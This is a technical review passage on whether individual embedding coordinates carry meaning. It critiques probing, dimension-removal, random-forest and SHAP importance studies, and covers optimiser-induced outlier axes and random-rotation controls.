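Fewer than 12 coordinates were enough for five of the nine properties in BERT, six in GPT-2 and three in MPNet. Karwa and Singh conclude that the information about most properties is concentrated in a small subset of coordinates.

Three checks support the coordinate scores. The 100 lowest-ranked coordinates did much worse than the top ones, with accuracies between 46 and 64 percent in BERT. Coordinates selected for one property generally did worse on a second property than the coordinates selected for that second property. On the unrelated pairs, which have no systematic difference to detect, even the probe on the whole embedding was right only 52 percent of the time. These checks establish that the score ranks informative coordinates above uninformative ones and that the method doesn't find differences in random pairs.

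These checks don't show whether the original axes are special, because Karwa and Singh did not rotate the embeddings or try random subsets. A concept spread along a random direction would pass the same checks. In the simple model with δ = 4.76, the 100 smallest coordinates also score close to chance, at 56.5 percent. The 25 largest coordinates for one concept are effectively a random 25 for an unrelated concept, so they would reach only 80.5 percent for that concept, compared with 98.5 percent for their own.

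One of their results comes close to a random-subset test. The 25 coordinates that scored highest for the unrelated pairs, an almost arbitrary choice, predicted tense in BERT with 91.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.75 percent for the whole embedding. Although 11 well-chosen coordinates may be enough to predict tense, a great many others also contain information about it.

The lists may still be shorter than chance would make them. For negation, the probe on BERT's whole embedding was right 99.25 percent of the time. In the simple model, that accuracy corresponds to δ = 2.43, and a random direction would then need about 70 coordinates to reach the 95 percent mark. BERT needed 11, which may reflect some real concentration. But the full probe had to fit 768 weights to about 1,600 sentences, so it was probably less accurate than the best possible probe, and the true separation may be larger.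 The noise in BERT's embeddings is also far from equal in all directions. Rotating the embeddings would settle the question with little extra computation.

The single coordinates in GPT-2 are harder to explain by chance, because the largest entry of a random direction would reach 95 percent accuracy only if δ were about 14. Those axes are probably special in some way, though not necessarily one related to the property. They may reflect sentence length, since changing a sentence from active to passive, or "is" to "could be", usually adds words. Timkey and van Schijndel found that dominant coordinates often respond to the first position in a text. If one token has a huge value and the analyst averages over all tokens, the average shrinks as the sentence gets longer, so the averaged coordinate varies with length. Tense rarely changes the number of words, and it needed 76 coordinates, which is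 consistent with this explanation. Length would not obviously explain definiteness, but the study would benefit from a comparison of pairs with equal length.

### Removing half of an embedding

The simple model also predicts that a random half of an embedding should work nearly as well as the whole. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, using six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They removed coordinates at random ten times for each encoder and averaged the results. The table shows the share of the original performance kept with half the coordinates, alongside the result of reducing the embeddings to the same size with principal components.

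| Model | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, principal components | Classification, random half | Classification, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Contriever | 87.3% | 77.3% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| E5-large | 95.9% | 90.6% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6% | 100.6% | 98.2% | 100.4% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9% | 100.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

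Removing half of the coordinates reduced performance by less than 10 percent in every case except retrieval with Contriever. Which half was removed hardly mattered, so it is unremarkable if the 50 percent of coordinates that a ranking places highest are sufficient.

Takeshita and colleagues tested whether three known irregularities of embedding spaces explain why performance survives truncation. They trained BERT and T5 further on sentence pairs, which made the embeddings less anisotropic and their coordinates less correlated, but truncation preserved about the same share of performance. Coordinates with unusually large values didn't explain it either. Removing them had no more effect than removing others, except in E5-Mistral, where retrieval improved slightly.

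They then removed one coordinate at a time and found that many removals improved performance. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 removals improved performance on the classification tasks. They call these coordinates degrading and suggest that a random half of the coordinates works well because the discarded half includes harmful coordinates as well as helpful ones.

That explanation may not be needed. In the simple model every coordinate helps, yet a random half of them still gives 94 percent of the full accuracy (92.1 out of 97.7). For E5-large, removing any single coordinate changed a classification score of about 0.714 by no more than a few ten-thousandths. If a coordinate has almost no effect, chance differences in the test data will make removing it look helpful nearly half the time.

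A coordinate that is really harmful should lower performance on many datasets. Takeshita and colleagues found that more than 20 percent of MPNet's coordinates were degrading on five of the 13 retrieval datasets, and they take this as a sign that datasets share degrading coordinates. But this could happen by chance, since 22 percent of coordinates would look harmful on exactly five datasets if every coordinate independently had a 40 percent chance of looking harmful on each one. Stronger evidence is that removing many degrading coordinates together raised Sentence-T5's retrieval score above the original. However, they apparently selected and tested the coordinates on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may be overfitting. Selecting coordinates on some datasets and testing them on others would show how much of the gain is real.

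Half of an embedding is not enough for some tasks. When Takeshita and colleagues removed the first half of Llama 3.1 8B's final hidden state, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68 to 58 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 76 to 1 percent. Solutions to these problems are many tokens long, and presumably a few wrong tokens are enough to make the solution wrong.

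### Good rankings, good probes and coordinates the model uses

To compare two rankings, researchers usually train a probe on the top coordinates of each and see which is more accurate. If each ranking comes with its own type of probe, a difference in accuracy could be due to the ranking or the probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two effects by combining every ranking with every probe. They used multilingual BERT embeddings in 156 settings, each a combination of a language, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers. The rankings came from linear-probe weights, the greedy Gaussian method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, and differences between class means. They also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random ranking.

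In almost half the settings, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with randomly ordered or even reversed coordinates than the linear probe was with its best coordinates. In other settings, the Gaussian probe failed because the coordinates weren't normally distributed, and the linear probe beat it even with a bad ranking. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorising words.

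The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of coordinates, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. A greedy search is good at finding the first few informative coordinates but can miss others, especially those whose values don't fit the distribution it assumes.

Rankings for different languages overlapped a lot. When coordinates were ranked by class-mean gap at layer 7, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, compared with an expected 13 for random lists. This is good evidence that the model represents number similarly in the two languages, but not that number is localised in those coordinates, because two languages that share a direction would also share its largest coordinates after any rotation of the embedding space.

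Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the top-ranked coordinates. Zeroing coordinates revealed little, because in most settings about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed without changing the model's word predictions. When predictions did change, the new words were mostly common ones like "and", or stray punctuation.

Moving the coordinates towards another class worked better. To change a word from present to past tense, they replaced each selected coordinate with

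h′ᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ(μ′ᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the coordinate's average for the present tense, μ′ᵢ is its average for the past, and αᵢ falls from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the last. A change counted as a success if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table shows the success rate at layer 12 once adding coordinates had stopped helping, with the number of coordinates changed in brackets.

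| Attribute | Probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Class-mean gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was best at finding small sets of coordinates for a probe, but it did worst here. Ranking by class-mean gaps usually had the highest success rate and needed the fewest coordinates, although it gave mediocre results with probes. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the coordinates that encode an attribute partly overlap with the ones the model uses for it.

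However, the test favours ranking by class-mean gaps, because the intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to its gap. For a given number of coordinates, this ranking therefore tends to move the embedding furthest. A fairer comparison would scale the changes so that every ranking moved the embedding the same distance. The larger movement may also explain why ranking by gaps caused more unwanted changes. With 50 coordinates for Spanish gender at layer 2, 49 percent of all predictions were wrong after the intervention, but only 37 percent showed the intended change of gender.

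## Random forests, boosted trees and SHAP values on embeddings

Many analysts rank embedding coordinates with a random forest or boosted trees, because the software computes an importance score for each coordinate. Each split in an ordinary tree uses only one coordinate, so rotating the embeddings changes the trees and therefore the scores.

### How trees split and how columns earn importance

To grow a classification tree, the software tries thresholds on the available columns at each node and keeps the split that leaves the two halves purest. The usual measure is Gini impurity. If a share p of the training examples at a node is positive, the impurity is

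G = 2p(1 − p)

which is 0 for a pure node and 0.5 for an even mix. A split that sends n_L of a node's n examples to the left and n_R to the right lowers the impurity by

ΔG = G(node) − (n_L/n) G(left) − (n_R/n) G(right)

The impurity importance of a column, also called gain, is the sum of ΔG over all splits on that column, each weighted by the share of training examples that reach it. A forest averages this over its trees. Regression trees use variance instead of Gini impurity.

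Permutation importance treats the model as a black box. The analyst shuffles column j in the test data and measures the damage:

PI(j) = accuracy on the test data − accuracy after shuffling column j

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time. Let f(S) be the model's expected prediction when only the columns in the set S are known. The SHAP value of column j, out of M columns, is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

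where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The weights make φⱼ the average change in the prediction when column j becomes known, over every order in which the columns could be revealed. The values for all columns add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

With 768 columns there are about 10²³¹ sets, so nobody can compute the sum directly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for trees. To estimate f(S), it follows the branch the input would take at each node that tests a column in S. At any other node it follows both branches, weighted by how many training examples went each way. It does this for all sets at once by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square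 of the depth, instead of doubling with every column.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed that gain can move in the wrong direction. In their example, model A predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both cough and fever and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the scores work out as follows:

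| | Model A, cough / fever | Model B, cough / fever |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 / 400 | 625 / 800 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 20 / 20 | 25 / 20 |

Cough's gain falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B, although its influence has grown. This happens because the second split gets more credit in both trees, and cough moves from the second split to the first, swapping places with fever. SHAP values avoid this flaw because a column's value never falls when a change to the model increases that column's effect. But this guarantee only covers models that use the same columns, so it doesn't apply when the axes change.

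### The same data rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and a text is positive when x₁ is above zero. One split on x₁ classifies every text correctly, so x₁ gets all the feature importance.

Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives new coordinates z₁ and z₂, which are again independent with variance 1, but a text is now positive when z₁ + z₂ is above zero. The best single split, at z₁ = 0, classifies only 75 percent of the texts correctly and lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375.

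To do better, the tree has to approximate the boundary with a staircase. Suppose it cuts the plane into k strips along z₁, each with an equal share of the texts, and then cuts each strip once along z₂. With the best thresholds, this tree has 2k leaves and misclassifies a share 1/(4k) of the texts. Reaching 99 percent accuracy takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves, where a single split was enough before.

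The table compares the two sets of axes. The permutation and SHAP scores are for a model that has learned the boundary perfectly.

| | Original axes | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Tree with one split, accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Impurity importance in a large forest, columns 1 / 2 | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Permutation importance, columns 1 / 2 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
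| Average absolute SHAP value, columns 1 / 2 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.27 / 0.27 |

All three scores are correct for the model they describe, since a model needs both columns after the rotation. This does not mean that the embeddings now represent the concept in a more distributed way, because the rotation leaves the texts, the distances between their embeddings and the labels unchanged.

The more columns a concept is spread over, the less important each one appears. If a concept's direction is spread equally over 200 independent columns, shuffling one of them changes only 3.2 percent of a perfect model's predictions. An importance plot would show 200 short bars, even though a linear probe can predict the concept without error.

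### Correlated columns

If one column is an exact copy of another, a split on either is equally good, so a forest that breaks ties at random gives each column half the impurity importance. With ten identical columns, each gets a tenth and may rank below a much weaker column that has no copies. A boosted model that always takes the first of several equal columns gives that column all the importance, even when the two models make identical predictions.

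How SHAP values divide credit between identical columns depends on how f(S) treats unknown columns. If a model uses only the first of two identical columns, a strict conditional expectation gives each half the credit, since knowing either reveals the prediction. TreeSHAP's walk down the tree gives the second column no credit, because no node tests it. Both answers are defensible, but an analyst who reads "coordinate 212 matters and coordinate 213 doesn't" needs to know which one the software computed.

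Permutation importance can mislead when columns are correlated, because shuffling one column breaks its relationship with the others. If two columns each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the real data and 1.41 after one of them is shuffled. Many of the shuffled rows therefore combine values that never occur together in the real data. The forest has no training examples like these, but its errors on them still count towards the column's importance.

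Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, simulated this with two groups of three correlated columns and two independent columns. Ordinary permutation ranked the independent columns as the least important. Conditional permutation, which shuffles a column only among rows with similar values in the related columns, ranked them as the most important, but it is too slow for large samples. Another remedy is to drop each column in turn and retrain the forest. This requires training one new forest per column, and it gives almost every coordinate of a redundant embedding a score near zero.

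Foote and Krizanc propose a check that needs less computation. For each shuffled row, they measure the distance to the training rows in the same leaves and compare it with the distance after shuffling a column of pure noise. If the first distance is clearly larger, the forest is extrapolating and the importance score is unreliable. In their simulations the check weakened well before 250 columns, because distances become hard to tell apart in high dimensions, so it isn't suitable for a raw embedding of 768 dimensions. Foote and Krizanc considered principal components, which are uncorrelated, but rejected them because "accurate importance scores for uninterpretable features do not do us much good". The same objection applies to the coordinates of most embeddings.

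### Tables where the axes matter

Dependence on the axes is a strength when columns have names. By Ng's theorem, described earlier, a rotation-invariant learner can need a number of training examples proportional to the number of columns, even if the label depends only on whether one column exceeds a threshold. Ng's examples of such learners include L2-penalised logistic regression, support vector machines and standard neural networks.

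More data reduces this handicap but doesn't remove it. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression with more examples than columns, where only s of the d columns matter and each label is drawn at random from the true probability. With n examples, a rotation-invariant learner's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the order of (d − 1)/n. A learner that exploits the axes can reduce this excess to the order of (s log d)/n. For 768 columns of which 5 matter, the numerators are 767 and 33, ignoring constant factors. The better learner in the proof is a linear model in which each weight is the product of two numbers, so an analyst who expects only a few columns to matter doesn't have to use trees.

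Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested the idea on real tables. On 45 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows each, random forests and boosted trees beat neural networks even after about 400 rounds of tuning per dataset. They then applied random rotations to the datasets with numerical columns. This reversed the ranking, and every neural network now beat the trees. Columns such as age and weight mean something individually, and a rotation mixes them with irrelevant columns. When they removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the trees lost less accuracy.

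In a more extreme case from particle physics, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, searched simulated collisions for a rare signal using four features designed by physicists, such as the mass of a particle jet. They scored each classifier by the share of signal it kept divided by the square root of the share of background it let through. Randomly rotating the four features halved the boosted trees' best score. With three columns of pure noise added before the rotation, the trees did no better than chance, although without a rotation they still worked with up to 50 noise columns. The rotation lowered a neural network's score only slightly.

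These results may not hold for embeddings. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded data in which every column records the same kind of signal, and an embedding's coordinates are closer to that kind of data than to columns such as age and weight. Their tables also differ from embeddings in how information is spread. Boosted trees trained on the less important half of a table's columns did poorly, whereas a random half of a text embedding usually performs almost as well as the whole.

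### Word origin in Hindi

*The power of context*, the Hindi study from the first section, applies a forest and SHAP values to embeddings in a typical way. Centuries of contact with Persian left Hindi with many pairs of near-synonyms, one from Sanskrit and one from Persian or Arabic, such as *rāṣṭra* and *qaum* for "nation". *The power of context* used 135 such pairs to test whether a word's origin still shows in how people use it. It trained word2vec vectors with 200 coordinates on a corpus of about 768 million tokens, then trained a forest of 50 shallow trees to predict origin from the vectors. Accuracy averaged about 88 percent across 100,000 random splits into training and test words.

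The design has two strengths. Word2vec doesn't use spelling, so the forest can't identify Persian words by their letters. Each meaning also appears once in each class, so topic can't predict the label. If anything, a test word's synonym in the training set should push the forest towards the wrong label, because the synonym has a similar vector and the opposite label.

The 100,000 splits reuse the same 270 words, so the result is less precise than 100,000 independent tests would make it. Treating the words as independent gives a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 270), or about 2 percentage points, so the accuracy is still far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A second model trained on a different corpus gave similar results and tended to misclassify the same words. The study therefore supports its main claim that something about origin, or something closely correlated with it, can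 be decoded from usage.

One such correlate is frequency. In the pair *desh* and *mulk*, both meaning "country", the Sanskrit word accounts for about 98 percent of the uses. If one origin tends to supply the rarer word, a forest could use frequency to predict origin, because word vectors also reflect frequency. The study found that frequent words were misclassified more often, but it reports no accuracy for a classifier that uses frequency alone. The 95 percent accuracy it reports after removing the 50 most often misclassified words also doesn't show whether the forest relies on frequency, since removing the hardest cases raises the accuracy of almost any classifier.

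The SHAP analysis adds much less. No coordinate stood out, which is consistent with either a single direction that mixes many coordinates or many unrelated cues.

The forest's design also keeps the SHAP values small. By default, the study's software considers only √200, or about 14, randomly chosen columns at each split. If the study kept that setting, even a coordinate that determined origin perfectly would be available on only about 30 percent of the paths through a tree with five levels, and its SHAP values would be around 0.15. The strongest coordinate in the study reached −0.10. The size of a coordinate's SHAP values relative to those of the others therefore matters more than their absolute size.

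Training the forest on fewer coordinates gives better evidence that the information is spread across many of them. Accuracy was slightly above 80 percent with the first 50 coordinates, and random subsets gave a similar curve. Under the simple model in the previous section, if 50 of 200 equally useful coordinates allow 80 percent accuracy, all 200 should allow about 95 percent. The forest reached only 88 percent, so it may have missed some of the available information, though 216 training words are few for any method.

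Three comparisons would make the study much more informative. An L2-penalised linear probe on the same splits would test whether one direction is enough. The random-rotation control would show whether the forest depends on the original coordinates at all. A classifier based only on frequency would show how much of the 88 percent can be reached without the embedding. All three would run in minutes on 270 words.

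### Better uses of trees on embeddings

The simplest improvement is to fit a linear probe alongside the forest. If the probe is as accurate, its direction is a better summary than 200 importance scores. If the forest is clearly more accurate, the analyst can rotate the embeddings and retrain the forest. If its advantage disappears, that advantage came from the original axes, and single coordinates are worth examining. An advantage that remains suggests a non-linear relation, such as a circular one. If the probe is more accurate than the forest, the SHAP values describe the weaker model.

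When a table mixes embeddings with named columns, the embedding needs a single score as a block. For the medical relapse study from the first section, *Reciprocal Co-Training* (Tian, Kitessa and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.686 for a forest on the clinical columns alone and 0.708 with five principal components from a language model added. The block therefore added 0.022, a much more modest contribution than a SHAP ranking with components in most of the top places would suggest.

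Even this gain is uncertain. The test set had about 440 patients, which gives a single AUC a standard error of roughly 0.027, although comparing two models on the same patients reduces the noise. The gain also can't come from new facts about the patients, because Tian and colleagues generated the text from the clinical columns. The components repeat information about age and relapse history, so SHAP divides the credit for that information between the components and the clinical columns.

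An analyst can also compute a block score from SHAP values by adding up the values of all the embedding's columns for each prediction, then averaging the absolute values of these sums. Taking absolute values before adding would ignore contributions that cancel out. If two components contribute +0.10 and −0.08 for a patient, the block contributes 0.02, but the absolute values add up to 0.18. For permutation importance, the analyst can shuffle the whole embedding between rows, which keeps its coordinates consistent with each other. Shuffling can still pair a 60-year-old's clinical data with a text about someone aged 34, so retraining without the block is safer when the text and the table overlap. Impurity importance is a poor choice for mixed tables because it favours columns with many possible thresholds, and an embedding coordinate has hundreds while a yes-or-no column has one.

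Oblique forests split on weighted sums of columns rather than on single columns. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (Rauniyar, 2025) describes several kinds. Rotation Forest applies principal components to random groups of columns before growing each tree. Canonical correlation forests use the labels to find new directions at every node, and SPORF tries random combinations of a few columns. Rauniyar's own method, JARF, first fits an ordinary forest and estimates how its predictions change as each column changes. It averages these slopes into a matrix H, multiplies the data by H, and trains a second ordinary forest on the result.

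If predictions depend on a single direction v, H is proportional to vvᵀ, and every new column is a multiple of v · x. One split on any of these columns then replaces the staircase of splits on the original coordinates. Ranking the new columns would be pointless because they differ only in scale. The useful output is v, the leading eigenvector of H, which an analyst can compare with a probe's direction.

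The evidence for JARF is mixed. On 15 classification tables, it raised the average Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance, from 0.704 for an ordinary forest to 0.810. But in a separate test of the method's components, replacing H with the identity matrix, which leaves an ordinary forest, lowered the score by only 0.036. In a simulation with a tilted boundary, Rauniyar reports that ordinary forests lost accuracy fastest as the angle grew from 15 to 60 degrees. But the loss should peak at 45 degrees, because swapping two columns turns a 60-degree problem into a 30-degree one. None of the benchmarks uses text embeddings, so it is still unknown how much oblique splits help with them.

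An analyst who wants an explanation in words can train the forest on named features. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for models that grade school essays. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to score about 12,700 responses to each of three prompts, with separate models for expression and for conventions such as grammar and punctuation. They also measured 61 features of each response, including sentence length and vocabulary, and trained forests to predict DeBERTa's scores from these features.

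Before looking at feature importance, they checked how well the forests reproduced DeBERTa's scores. The forests explained 81 to 95 percent of the variance on held-out responses. Regressions on six predefined groups of measurements explained only 33 to 57 percent, even on the data used to fit them. Without this check, a SHAP ranking could describe a forest that behaves quite differently from DeBERTa.

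Hemenway and Wolfe stress that the SHAP values explain the forest, not DeBERTa's internal computations. A forest can reproduce a grade from essay length even if DeBERTa responds to the quality of the argument, as long as longer essays tend to be better argued. Correlated columns are also a problem here because many of the 61 measurements are computed from others. "Evidence strength", for example, combines references to the text with a measure of completeness, so SHAP divides credit among the three. The ranking is most reliable for whole families of measurements, such as vocabulary or sentence structure. A teacher can compare a ranking of these families with the grading rubric, which would be impossible with a ranking of DeBERTa's 768 coordinates.

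## When single coordinates do carry meaning

DeBERTa's 768 coordinates have no labels, but they may still differ from random directions. A space has a privileged basis if the architecture or training makes its axes special. Ranking single coordinates can be worthwhile in such a space, though the special axes don't always correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

### Outliers and the kurtosis test

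*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studies the hidden states, each with 1,280 coordinates, of a transformer with 200 million parameters. It defines an outlier as a value above 6 or below −6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier over about 131,000 tokens. This was unexpected because a feature along a random direction adds only about 1/√1,280 of its size, or 3 percent, to each coordinate.

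To avoid relying on a threshold, they used kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. For one token's hidden state h, it is

κ = mean of (hᵢ − h̄)⁴ / [mean of (hᵢ − h̄)²]²

where h̄ is the average of the coordinates and both means run over the coordinates. The entries of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a normal distribution, and sums of normal variables are normal too. If every feature has a random direction, the coordinates of h should therefore look normal, which gives a kurtosis of 3.

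A single outlier can raise the kurtosis of a vector's coordinates far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Suppose 767 coordinates are standard normal and one equals 30. The kurtosis is then about 224. A random rotation spreads the outlier across all the coordinates, which changes a typical coordinate by only about 1, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where kurtosis was far above 3 on the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

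A high kurtosis is good evidence that some axes are special, but it is little evidence about the rest. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary either. If coordinate 212 of 768 were +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and the others were standard normal, the kurtosis would still be close to 3.

### How the optimiser favours some axes

The cause was not obvious, because a transformer can make the same predictions when its hidden states are rotated. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a normalisation that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then suspected rounding errors, but rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

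Models trained with fixed random rotations between the hidden states and the layers that read and write them predicted text as well as the original model. Their hidden states had a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. In the coordinates that the layers used for their computations, the extreme values reappeared when all layers shared one rotation but almost disappeared when each layer had its own. The extreme values therefore follow the axes in which the layers' weights are stored, which suggests that Adam, the optimiser that adjusted those weights, causes them.

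Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss and η the step size. Adam changes each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradient is (10, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1), which is 39 degrees away from the gradient. With the axes rotated so that the gradient lies along the first one, Adam moves along the gradient itself. Gradient descent takes the same step in both cases.

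Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not test other optimisers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using several optimisers, including OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam they designed. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the resulting step back. The last column of the table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

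| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without m's averaging) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent, 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam gives the most informative comparison, because its model trained for as long as Adam's and predicted nearly as well. But all five models also had a modified attention mechanism and a normalisation with a single learned scale. With ordinary attention, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 323, and with LayerNorm it was 188. Adam is therefore a major cause of outliers but not the only one. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) offers a reason models might need outliers. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. The paper also reports that building this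 rescaling into the architecture reduces the extreme values, even with Adam.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested whether Adam depends on the axes inside attention heads. He made two copies of a small transformer. In one copy, he rotated each head's query and key weights by the same matrix, which leaves every attention score unchanged. The copies started out computing the same function, then trained on addition modulo 47 with the same data in the same order. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 percent of their size. With gradient descent, they stayed as close as two copies that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷.

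The experiment shows that the choice of axes affects what Adam learns, but not that the resulting coordinates are meaningful. Singh also shows mathematically that RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor depend on the axes, whereas Muon and Shampoo do not. This matters for newer models, since *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2 pretrained the trillion-parameter model with a version of Muon. Even then, developers usually use Adam for the input vectors, so the axes of such a model could be special for other reasons.

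### What outlier coordinates do

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates in the last layer that are extreme for at least half of inputs. They set these coordinates to zero and measured how often each model still predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
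|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier coordinates raise the scores of common tokens. When all coordinates except its 36 outliers were set to zero, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. For the tokens whose scores they raise, these 36 coordinates contribute about as much to the score as the other 5,084. The other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

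Gemma and OPT hardly use their outliers for prediction, and Stable LM seems to use them differently. This variation may explain why Timkey and van Schijndel could remove the coordinates that dominated cosines in GPT-2 and XLNet with so little effect. Kaul and colleagues suggested that outlier channels are artefacts of the optimiser with no meaning of their own. This is compatible with some models using outliers for prediction, since a model can come to depend on a coordinate it would not have needed under another optimiser.

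These outlier coordinates have a clear function, but a reader could easily mislabel it from an importance ranking. If the positive texts in a dataset tend to stop just before "the", the outliers may rank highly for whatever concept the labels are supposed to represent.

### Special axes that match concepts only weakly

Even without extreme values, coordinates could be more meaningful than random directions. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* by running the same 627 sentences through pairs of language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They left out the first token because its very large values had inflated the results.

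The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but positive for all 12 pairs. The original axes also matched labelled properties slightly better than randomly rotated ones, with average gains of 0.018 for syntax and 0.054 for ratings of how strongly words evoke the senses. Rotations chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original axes. Between models that differed only in their random seed, the gap grew from about 0.003 to 0.014 during training, so most of the preference for the original axes is learned.

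*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this. It concludes that the axes of nine Pythia-70m models, trained from different seeds, are related by what look like uniformly random rotations. Part of its evidence is the distance between the best-fitting rotation Q and the identity matrix I, which matched the expected √(2d) to within 0.1 percent. But for any rotation,

|Q − I|² = 2d − 2 tr(Q)

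where tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to 0. If two models had exactly the same axes in a different order, it would be about 1. With Pythia-70m's 512 coordinates, the distances are 32.00 and 31.97, so this measurement can hardly tell random axes from reordered ones. De Varda and colleagues' matching allows any order and finds a weak preference that the distance would miss.

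Models can represent concepts along axes other than their original ones. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, chose a random set of axes before training a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and added a penalty that encouraged its middle layers to use them. The trained model used the chosen axes with no loss of quality on standard tests.

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) makes the strongest claim for single coordinates, reporting that their signs carry semantic content in seven models for language, images and audio. That alone would not make the axes special, because signs preserve information about similarity on almost any axes. If two embeddings are at an angle of θ degrees, a coordinate has the same sign in both with probability 1 − θ/180 after a random rotation, so at 60 degrees two thirds of the signs agree on average. A sign-based method therefore needs the random-rotation control as much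 as a ranking does.

### Axes built into the architecture

A transformer's feed-forward block computes W_out σ(W_in x), and its neurons are the coordinates of σ(W_in x). Because σ acts on each coordinate separately, its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, a σ that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. This also explains why rotating a layer of ResNet-50 reduced the number of units that matched concepts, but not in the versions without an activation function.

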